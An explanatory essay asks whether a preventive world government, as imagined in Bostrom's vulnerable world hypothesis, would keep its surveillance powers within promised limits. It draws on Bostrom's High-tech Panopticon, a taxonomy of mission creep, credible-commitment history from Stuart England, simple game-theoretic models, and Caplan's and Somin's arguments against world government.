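# Would a preventive world government restrain its own surveillance powers?

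## What would a preventive world government watch, and what limits are promised?

A preventive world government is a global authority, single or federal, with the power to detect and stop uses of technology that could devastate civilisation. No such government exists. The idea comes from writers on catastrophic risk, who argue that if a weapon became both devastating and easy to make, one unwatched country or even one unwatched person could undo everyone else's precautions. Such an authority would have to monitor people, laboratories or computers all over the world. Those who take the idea seriously usually promise that the monitoring would be used only to prevent catastrophe.

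The promise faces the credibility problem: it is hard to convince people that an authority will keep to promised limits once it has the power to ignore them. An authority that can watch every kitchen for signs of a bomb can also watch for signs of a strike or a banned religion. How serious the problem is depends on how much the authority needs to see and exactly what its proponents promise.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

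The best-known argument for such powers is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

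His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. In his hypothetical, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because physicists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and no government could rid the world of glass and metal.

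The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, even ones that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

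Threats of punishment do not deter those few, the "apocalyptic residual". Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which in a population of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. He guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need one willing user to devastate civilisation or many thousands, and halving the group prevents the devastation only if the number needed falls between the group's old size and its new one. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three orders of magnitude, the halving cuts the risk by about 10 per cent; across six, it cuts the risk by about 5 per cent.

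How reliable surveillance must be depends on the weapon. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if they could make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, missing one group would be enough to cause those deaths.

Bostrom considers two other options first. He thinks halting invention would be unrealistic and ruinous, and re-engineering human motives would have to succeed almost everywhere. He then turns to preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing is the ability to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. Global governance is the ability to solve the gravest coordination problems between states, even when some have strong reasons to defect. Some dangers, such as a technology that rewards whichever state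 strikes first, call mainly for global governance. The single-release pathogen calls for both, since surveillance in one country does not protect against a release in another. On his account, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

The global part need not be a world government in the ordinary sense. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter restatement for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe also allow for a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they do not choose among the three.

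### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might look like. The name refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without being seen. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's activity in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

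When the software finds something suspicious, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, then decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who keeps refusing to stop faces arrest or another penalty. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space, as they would in most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

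To protect privacy in the sketch, software blurs intimate body parts and can also hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Human overseers and other software closely monitor the freedom officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom offers these details only as illustration, and in a note he suggests panels of randomly chosen citizens as alternative reviewers.

Blurring and redaction limit what the officers see but not what the tags record, because software can pick out a rare act of preparation only by examining all the ordinary acts around it. Encryption doesn't protect wearers either, because the tag films the keyboard and the screen. Even if the software raised a false alarm about each of eight billion wearers only once in ten years, officers would still look into the lives of about two million innocent people every day.

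Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to around $140 a year, the whole world population could be monitored continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not claim that the cost has fallen that far, but he expects cheap cameras, storage and computing to make the system affordable before long. The software matters most because it replaces human watchers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance.

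Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself even if it were never used against catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so save money on police, courts and prisons. This is awkward for the promise of a single purpose, because ordinary law enforcement is already part of the case for building the system.

### What Bostrom promises, and what he leaves open

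The main limit is that Bostrom's argument supports only the capacity to suppress, very reliably, activities that a very large supermajority of both the population and power-weighted domestic interests strongly disapproves of. Between states, it supports only institutions able to resolve conflicts that would otherwise devastate civilisation. It gives no reason to make states cooperate on many other matters. The argument also doesn't require the authority to use only fully legitimate means. A dominant superpower that imposed a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis.

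Chris Leong described a stricter limit in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (2020), a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. His system would look only for threats above a certain scale, and advanced technology might prevent people from accessing the information in any other circumstance.

The two limits cover different acts. Murder and burglary easily pass a test of supermajority condemnation but fail a test of scale. In many places and periods, the same would be true of a heretical faith or a minority's sexual conduct. Bostrom warns that ubiquitous surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. But his supermajority condition describes how far his argument reaches, and he proposes no body that would hold an authority to it.

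His other concession is a standby system, a surveillance system that a government builds in advance and leaves largely unused until an emergency. The case for it is that a worldwide system would take many years to build, while there might be only hours or days of warning. For example, a laboratory might publish a result in *Science*, and a blogger might soon explain how anybody could use it to kill on a mass scale. Keeping the system on standby would spare people some of the intrusion in the meantime.

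Legal limits on surveillance would not remove all of its dangers. Bostrom quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials scrupulously obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool if the wrong people took power. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

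Bostrom hopes that structured transparency could reduce that risk, but leaves open how likely it is to work. Structured transparency means designing information flows so that a decision-maker learns only the specific facts needed for an approved purpose. In note 55, he lists ways a well-meant project could go wrong. People might subvert it while putting it into practice. Bugs or institutional flaws might appear only after it has run normally for a while. Or the system might work exactly as designed, with the original authority keeping every promise, and still inspire others to build surveillance systems without its democratic safeguards. But he also suggests that a careful project begun in calm might pre-empt a worse one begun in a crisis.

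Bostrom gives no overall verdict on stronger surveillance and global governance. He claims only a *pro tanto* reason for them, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them already well known. Bostrom and van der Merwe also decline to judge whether the benefits outweigh the downsides.

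Readers often miss that Bostrom stops short of advocating mass surveillance. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported that he had suggested fitting everyone with a freedom tag, though the same article quoted him as saying that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, was also sloppy on this point in places, as its author conceded to a commenter, while noting that it elsewhere called his case *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it. The correction is fair to Bostrom, but it doesn't make the promised limits more credible. His argument, the most prominent one for these powers, includes a few sentences on how designers might restrain them but no argument that the holders would stay restrained.

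### From a few facilities to everyone

Surveillance could range from inspecting a limited number of sites to the Panopticon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the limited kind, checking that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 its safeguards covered 190 states, and it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors need to see nuclear material, the places that hold it and the accounts that states keep of it. They have little need to know what anyone does at home. Such limited inspection is enough because a bomb needs scarce material, which would not be true in the "easy nukes" scenario.

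A wider regime tracks materials and equipment through the economy. For example, a US Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, covers companies that make and sell synthetic nucleic acids (made-to-order DNA and RNA) to people in the United States, and companies that sell the machines for making them. According to a summary by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have a year to issue regulations, and the companies would have to screen all orders. This kind of monitoring requires knowing who is buying what, and nearly all the buyers will be doing legitimate work.

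A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so the seller knows about the purchase of the machine but not the sequences the owner later makes. Somebody has to monitor the machine or its user to see those sequences. The Arms Control Association, in *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, judges that neither national nor international rules adequately address the risk. Bostrom would prefer that a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, which would keep the monitoring at the supplier.

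At a further level of surveillance, the authority watches selected people. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better monitoring of scientists at work. For an emergency, he mentions a partial Panopticon in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. The monitors then need personal histories and, for people wearing tags, nearly all other information about them. Deciding whom to watch also requires information about people who are not selected.

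Universal monitoring covers everyone, so it needs no list of targets. Bostrom argues that it becomes necessary when the ingredients are everywhere and anyone might use them. He recommends starting with partial measures, but warns that each covers only some scenarios and may protect for only a while. How much monitoring the world would need remains unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that cites him, lists as an open question the least intervention in other countries that would keep the world stable, and gives AI-enabled surveillance as its example. Anyone who promises narrow monitoring today is therefore doing so without knowing how broad it would have to be.

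### Four routes of mission creep

The promise usually takes the legal form of purpose limitation, a rule that bars officials from gathering data for one stated purpose and using it for another. How much the rule restrains an authority depends on how the authority words the purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, notes that better surveillance could help catch bioterrorists and groups plotting a coup. Both aims are defensible, but a mandate to look for coup plotters gives an authority a reason to watch its political opponents.

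Mission creep is the spread of a monitoring power beyond the purpose lawmakers or treaty parties authorised it for. Writers on data and tools call it "function creep", which Bert-Jaap Koops's *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". It can happen in four ways, which call for different defences. Suppose a global authority keeps a register of every order for synthetic DNA, under a charter that allows searches only for dangerous pathogens.

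In a breach, officials break the rules in force. For example, an analyst searches the register to find out where his former wife, a biologist, now works.

An authorised expansion is a lawful change to the rules that allows new uses. For example, after a scandal over counterfeit medicines, the member states might vote to open the register to customs police.

Outside use occurs when another body obtains the authority's data or access for its own purposes. For example, a member state's security service might place an agent on the authority's staff and copy its records to trace exiled scientists.

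Growth under the same purpose happens when the original purpose comes to require watching more people or things. Suppose a new method lets hobbyists assemble long strands of DNA from common reagents. The authority, still looking only for pathogens, begins to log what schools buy and then puts cameras in home workshops. This is "creep" only in a loose sense, since the purpose hasn't changed, though that makes little difference to the people in the workshops.

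Purpose limitation forbids breaches and outside use, though somebody still has to detect them. Its only protection against authorised expansion is a rule that the same lawmakers can repeal. It does not limit growth under the same purpose, which the vulnerable world hypothesis makes likely, since the central worry behind it is that mass destruction will get easier. Anyone who accepts inspections of a few facilities for that reason has already accepted the reason for watching reagents, and then people, if the technology becomes cheap enough.

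In reply to Leong's question, one commenter predicted that governments would lobby to use the system against conventional terrorism too, until it became general-purpose surveillance. The commenter preferred targeted record-keeping, like that for gun sales. Leong agreed that mass surveillance would be terrifying, but said that record-keeping works tolerably when an attacker can kill only a hundred people. He expected it to fail once an attacker could kill tens of thousands or millions.

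## Why is a promise of restraint hard to believe?

In *Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 essay arguing for the proposed US Constitution, James Madison wrote that the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". The powers that help a government control people also help it escape control. Madison thought the main control was the government's dependence on the people. Experience had shown that this was not enough, so he also wanted "auxiliary precautions" that set one officeholder's ambition against another's.

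A preventive world government would face the same difficulty with much stronger powers. Suppose its founders sincerely promise to search only for pathogens. People deciding whether to accept its authority would still need to know whether later leaders, or the same founders ten years on, will have a reason to keep that promise. A commitment is credible if keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Sincerity doesn't guarantee this, and even an insincere promise can be credible if breaking it would do the promiser too much harm.

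### How the English Crown became a safe borrower

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use the debts of English kings to study why a ruler's promises are hard to believe. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and repaid the principal only in 1628.

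A ruler can make such promises believable by building a record of keeping them, or by submitting to rules that leave no room to break them. North and Weingast have very seldom seen the first method work. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but future loans matter little to him during a war he may not survive. Kings also defaulted when a better source of money appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Reputation would probably be a weak restraint on a preventive world government too, because it would exist to deal with emergencies. An official who believes that an engineered plague is days away has little reason to worry about the government's reputation in ten years.

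Taking away the Crown's most abused powers was not enough either. In 1641 its opponents abolished the Star Chamber, the court through which the king enforced his proclamations. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the later Stuart kings still nearly escaped Parliament's control by choosing who sat in it. They gave the boroughs, the towns that elected members of Parliament, new charters that disenfranchised much of the opposition. Of the 104 members the rechartered boroughs returned in the mid-1680s, only one belonged to the Whigs, the party opposed to the king.

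In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters removed James II and gave the throne to William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, and Parliament soon gained the right to audit its spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast call the settlement self-enforcing because both sides had their own reasons to keep to it. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, so its threat to remove another was believable. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which removed a major motive for the Crown to seize money.

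Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to believe the government's promises, though they accept that economic conditions also helped.

Later economic historians disputed what the interest rates show. Gregory Clark (1996) found no break around 1688 in the returns on private capital. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the Revolution. North and Weingast's own figures partly support this objection, since the loans at 14 per cent date from 1693 and 1694, after the main reforms. The growth of the debt is better evidence that something changed quickly. But if trust took decades to develop, a preventive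 world government would have a problem, because its subjects would have to accept its surveillance before it had any record.

The English settlement also depended on conditions that such a government would lack. According to North and Weingast, one reason Parliament did not abuse its new power as the king had is that the civil-war generation had destroyed the central administrative apparatus that enforced royal encroachments. Many interests would have opposed even a limited replacement because they expected it to grow. The king also had no standing army, and with one he would probably have won. A preventive world government would begin by building such an apparatus, and the standby system that Bostrom considers would keep one ready for use. The king's creditors could also refuse to lend again, but people under compulsory surveillance have no similar way to withhold their data.

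### Who punishes a powerful promise-breaker?

Private parties can make believable promises because courts will enforce their contracts. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains why this doesn't work for bargains with the powerful. The theorem in the title is that, if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on efficient policies whoever holds power. For example, citizens could pay a ruler to give up a harmful privilege. Acemoglu objects that the ruler could take the payment and keep the privilege, because no outside party can force him to honour the deal. If one could, citizens would need a reason to trust that party instead.

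*Sovereignty as Exchange of Political Property Rights*, an article first published in *Public Choice*, defines a sovereign in part as a party to political exchange that does not rely on third-party enforcement. Foreign rivals and the possibility of emigration put some outside pressure on existing states, but a world government would face neither.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, gives some support to the general argument. It found that participants reached better social outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. But in a laboratory the experimenter enforces the rules, and a world government would have no one outside it to do that.

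Without an outside enforcer, the governed have to punish violations themselves. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. Suppose an authority rules two groups, neither strong enough to remove it alone. Each will resist only if it expects the other to join in. The authority can then abuse one group and leave the other alone, or even share the gains with it. Weingast argues that citizens find such asymmetries difficult to resolve without some central coordination, and that democracy is stable only when officials have their own interest in respecting its limits.

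A clear charter helps because everyone knows what counts as a violation. People can more easily unite to defend "no searches except for listed pathogens" than "no disproportionate monitoring". But surveillance is usually secret, and its abuse may fall on a small group, such as exiled scientists or a banned church. Bostrom's supermajority condition would not help such a group, since a majority has the least reason to resist persecution of people it already dislikes.

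### When restraint stops paying

A small model shows why surveillance is a special case. The numbers are only an illustration.

An authority gains *b* if it misuses its powers. Citizens then remove it with probability *q*, and it loses *L* if removed. Its expected loss from misuse is *qL*, so it keeps its promise of restraint as long as *qL* exceeds *b*.

Suppose misuse would gain the government 2 (*b*), with a 5 per cent chance (*q*) of losing 100 (*L*). The expected loss is 5, so the government does better to restrain itself. But if the misuse consists of watching political opponents, and this cuts *q* to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 1 and misuse becomes the better choice, even though the charter and the penalty have not changed. Misuse is the better choice whenever *q* is below *b* divided by *L*, which here is 2 per cent.

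Removal requires citizens to discover the misuse, enough of them to agree to act, and their attempt to succeed. If the chances of these steps are 50, 50 and 20 per cent, the probability of removal, *q*, is 5 per cent. Greater secrecy might halve the chance of discovery, which would reduce *q* to 2.5 per cent and leave restraint just worthwhile. But officials can also use surveillance to see which opponents are in contact and to learn of a planned protest. If surveillance halves the chance of every step, *q* falls to about 0.6 per cent.

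Surveillance power weakens the threat of punishment behind its own limits, because an official who misuses a surveillance system may find out who is about to expose him. Stealing from a road-building budget would make him richer but wouldn't give him that information.

A harsher penalty is an imperfect remedy, because raising *L* also gives the authority more to gain from reducing *q*. If *q* is 1 per cent, *L* must exceed 200 before restraint is the better choice again. When *L* is 100, cutting *q* from 5 to 1 per cent reduces the authority's expected loss by 4, twice what it gains directly from the misuse. When *L* is 200, the reduction is 8. Leaders who have already broken the rules and expect prison if they lose power therefore have a reason to watch their opponents, even if surveillance brings them no other benefit.

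Citizens may also hesitate to remove the authority. People can usually dismiss a national government and live with some disorder until the next one settles in. But if they believe that only a world authority protects them from a deadly pathogen, they may not risk removing it over its treatment of one group of dissidents. The threat of removal therefore weakens as the case for having the authority gets stronger.

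Spying on the opposition can also raise *q* if someone exposes it and the scandal unites people who would otherwise have stayed passive. The model shows a way restraint can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen, because nobody knows the real values for a government that doesn't exist.

### More power and new leaders

So far the gain, the penalty and the people in charge have stayed the same. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what happens when they change. The paper is about how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest suppose that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Rivals who expected to be crushed might start a war to prevent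 this. The paper does not discuss a global monitoring authority, but two of the problems it describes would apply to one.

They call the first the power shift problem. A promise made today has to hold when the promiser is much stronger, and a penalty that looks heavy now may be trivial by then. In the model above, *b* would rise while *q* and *L* fell. A young monitoring authority would depend on its member states for money, staff and police. Ten years later it might hold files on every minister who votes on its budget. Its good conduct while it was weak would be little evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

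The other problem is type shift. In game theory, a player's "type" is a hidden characteristic, which here means how much a government would want to abuse its power. A government's type can change because its personnel are replaced, and because the same people may want different things once dominance is within reach. The standard models assume that type is fixed. Even a test that reliably identified trustworthy founders would therefore be of little use in predicting how their successors would behave.

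Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival could tolerate. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, *c* the rival's loss from fighting now, and *V* the rival's loss if it doesn't fight and the state then turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if *pV* is no greater than *c*, so *p* can be at most *c/V*.

The same rule can apply to a country deciding whether to accept global monitoring, where *c* is the loss from staying out and *V* is the loss from abuse. If abuse would be 20 times as bad as staying out, the country should accept only if the chance of abuse is 5 per cent or less. Suppose each new leadership has an independent 2 per cent chance of being abusive. The chance that at least one has been abusive is already about 6 per cent by the third leadership and about 33 per cent by the twentieth.

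Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the American case than these problems might suggest. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would exploit it, so a modest reassurance could be enough to prevent a war. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rivals caught up. A preventive world government would have a harder task. The danger that justifies it might never go away, so its promise would have to hold for as long as it ruled.

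### Costly signals and foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals from foreclosure guarantees. Costly signals use costs to reveal the promiser's intentions or change its incentives. Foreclosure guarantees are actions taken in advance that make the promise very difficult or impossible to break.

Some signals cost the same whether or not the promiser later behaves well. For example, a monitoring authority could build and staff an expensive privacy office, but this would prove little, because leaders who planned to abuse their power would pay for one too. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained state will pay at most *c*, its own loss from the war it hopes to avoid. An aggressive state will pay up to *c* plus everything it expects to gain from domination. A signal expensive enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one as well.

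Penalties that fall only on a government that breaks its promise are more useful. A government can "tie its hands" by promising publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. If that damage is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, even an aggressive government will keep it, so nobody needs to know whether the government is aggressive. This is the same condition as in the earlier model when punishment is certain. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would be enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreigners, and other states may have no way to hold a dominant power to account.

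A monitoring authority could avoid some of these difficulties by giving others control over something it would lose if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Similarly, member states could host the authority's computers and disconnect them after an abuse. This would deter the authority only if the computers were worth more to it than the abuse, and a strong enough authority might take them back by force. Disconnecting them would also end the monitoring that protects the member states.

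A foreclosure guarantee would make the leaders' intentions matter much less, because an abusive leader who inherited only restricted tools would have little to misuse. In the American case, it might mean AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse even when their operators ask. A monitoring authority might use sensors that detect pathogens but cannot record voices, and it might use cryptography to place similar limits on its databases.

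People outside the authority would still have to verify that the sensors had no hidden functions and that no secret network existed alongside them, and it is difficult to prove that something does not exist. Another difficulty resembles what Patell and Guest call the succession problem, in which an AI system with a guarantee might help build a new one without it. The authority's next generation of sensors could likewise drop the limit.

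A preventive world government's promise of restraint is harder to believe because its surveillance might have to expand even if its purpose stayed the same. A sensor that detects only pathogens would be useless against "easy nukes", so the authority would want permission to install new equipment as new dangers appeared. A guarantee that allowed this would also leave room for abuse, but a stricter one might prevent the authority from doing its job. Patell and Guest raise another objection to permanent guarantees, that a technology able to lock in good principles could also lock in malicious ones. They conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough, though several together might be.

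### Officials with consciences and habits

All these models treat the authority as one calculating actor. But a real agency employs thousands of people, and many of them follow rules they could safely break, perhaps from professional pride, respect for the law or habit. North's *Institutions* counts customs, traditions and codes of conduct among the constraints on behaviour, alongside constitutions and laws.

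A leader who wants to spy on opponents needs analysts, engineers and lawyers, most of whom gain nothing from it. If ten people have to take part, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and exposing the plan, the chance that at least one will expose it is about 40 per cent. That makes it much harder to keep *q* as low as 1 per cent, which could change the result. The protection is weaker if software does most of the surveillance, as in Bostrom's Panopticon. With only two people involved, the chance of exposure falls to about 10 per cent.

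North's definition leaves open how strong such norms are, and the English case suggests that they need protection. Chief Justices Coke and Crew ruled against the Crown, and their kings dismissed them. North and Weingast report that this pressure eventually produced judges who mostly supported the Crown. The judges' professional independence therefore restrained the king only until he replaced them. Norms can also encourage wider surveillance. Analysts who take pride in never missing an attack will want more data, and they may sincerely believe that they are right to ask for it.

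The model also covers only breaches, not the other three routes of mission creep. Authorised expansion and growth under the same purpose break no promise, so citizens have no breach to rally against. When outsiders use the system, the authority may itself be a victim.

A more basic objection, which Moe makes in *Power and Political Institutions*, is that this kind of theory starts from voluntary exchange among rational individuals and never makes power a fundamental part of the explanation. England's propertied classes had a Parliament and could offer the Crown money in return for limits on its power. A preventive world government might not begin with such a bargain. Bostrom's argument allows for a dominant superpower to impose a world government in an emergency, in which case the people under it would have had no chance to demand a veto or a way to remove it.

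## Does a world government lose the checks that hold a state?

A government that misuses surveillance faces checks besides its own voters. Rival states may weaken or overthrow it. Its people can move abroad, or compare their lives with those of people in better-run countries. Provinces with their own police and taxes can resist it, and the staff and companies that run its surveillance can refuse to help or tell the press. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and its people would have no other country to move to or compare it with. Provinces, staff and companies might still restrain it, but only if its control of monitoring didn't weaken them.

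### Rival states

Immanuel Kant wanted to abolish war, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred separate states to a single state formed by one power overrunning the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal state would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary federation of states instead.

Modern surveillance weakens the part of Kant's argument that depends on distance. Software that classifies video costs about as much to run for a remote village as for the capital. A despotism with Bostrom's Panopticon might therefore survive where Kant expected it to collapse.

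"The totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines how the worst governments of the twentieth century ended. He calls regimes totalitarian if they tried to remake human nature through terror, with one party controlling the armed forces, the economy and all means of communication. Nazi Germany fell only to military defeat, and Caplan sees no serious internal opposition to Hitler once he was dictator. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course after their most tyrannical leaders died. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union disintegrated in 1991.

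Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He thinks the main reason for the new leaders' unwillingness was probably that neighboring countries were freer. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals, perhaps far enough for them to remove it at little risk.

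A world totalitarian government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence of a better way to live, and it could stagnate without being overtaken. Caplan admits that there are few historical cases to learn from, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

He nevertheless gives probabilities, which he describes as guesswork. He puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years at 5 per cent. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the next 1,000 years, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. In a world with cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality traits, he estimates the chance at 3 per cent if parents stay free to make their own reproductive choices and 10 per cent if governments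 regulate the technology extensively. If nearly all the danger comes from a world with a single country, the 5 and 25 per cent figures imply about a 20 per cent chance that such a world will arise.

The 25 per cent estimate does not measure the risk of mission creep, since a preventive world government could hunt dissidents for decades without trying to remake human nature or lasting for a millennium. Losing foreign rivals may matter less for this milder kind of abuse. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian regimes have been quite durable even with free neighbours, because many provide reasonable prosperity and contact with the outside world demoralises them only mildly.

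Caplan also doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian rule last longer. Soviet leaders after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the regime came from hidden sceptics inside the party. Caplan worries more about brain scans that might find such sceptics, or drugs that let a dictator live indefinitely. But a freedom tag would record what officials said to their spouses and friends, which would probably expose some of the sceptics too.

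Bostrom accepts part of this argument. He mentions a "single point of failure" as one of the few drawbacks of global governance. If a harmful interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because the rulers might never allow experiments that could reveal a better system. In correspondence with Caplan, however, he suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan agreed that a world government would begin democratically, but saw at least a modest probability that it would later become totalitarian, with no free country left as a safety valve.

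### Would peace remove the excuse for surveillance?

Supporters of a world government can reply that rivalry between states has also done much to create the powers that need checking. Madison told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that governments had always turned their defences against foreign danger into instruments of tyranny at home. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war", meaning that European rulers built much of their machinery for taxing and controlling people in order to fight each other. In Orwell's *1984*, which Caplan cites on this point, three totalitarian powers sustain one another by staying at war.

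A world government would have no enemy state to spy on or fight, so it could keep a smaller army and would have less reason to hide its methods. Both would make it easier to restrain. The English king's lack of a standing army, for example, helped Parliament defeat the Crown.

But fear of an engineered plague can justify the same secrecy and searches as fear of an invasion, and no peace treaty would end it. A preventive world government would also be looking for a few would-be mass murderers among its own eight billion subjects, so it would have reason to suspect anyone and to keep secret what triggers an alarm. Caplan argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever large movements come to believe that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger, and he fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will become the rationale for world government.

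### Emigration and the example of other countries

The law professor Ilya Somin supports free migration and dislikes nationalism, but he opposes world government in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. His main concern is losing "foot voting", in which people choose a government by moving to it. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy. Someone who emigrates is much more likely to get a different government, so they have good reason to learn about it first. Governments also compete for workers and investment, which limits how heavily they can tax and regulate.

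Somin concedes that a world state might expand foot voting by removing barriers to migration, since regions could still differ in the matters left to them. But the government would have to watch people in every region for signs of a catastrophic weapon, because a would-be bomb-maker could work in any region it left unmonitored. People therefore could not escape monitoring by moving, even if the government opened every border.

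Robert Wright thinks people should accept a loss of this kind. In a passage from *Nonzero* (2000) that Caplan quotes, he asks whether readers would rather give up "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life". In his example, international inspectors would search a freezer for anthrax only if evidence cast suspicion on its owner, which he considers unlikely. Caplan calls this best-case thinking. The example assumes that inspectors need evidence before they search, and anyone who doubted that they would follow that rule would have no other government to move to.

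Monitoring everyone would also make it harder to learn whether monitoring works. Suppose one country keeps a register of DNA orders and its neighbour does not. If neither suffers an attack in 20 years, people in the first country can question whether they need the register. The comparison would give them some evidence, though it would be weak because catastrophic attacks are rare. If every country kept a register, officials could credit it with preventing attacks, and nobody could point to a country that had avoided them without one. A world authority could still test some of its rules, for example by deleting records after one year in some regions and after five in others, but it could hardly leave a region unmonitored as an experiment.

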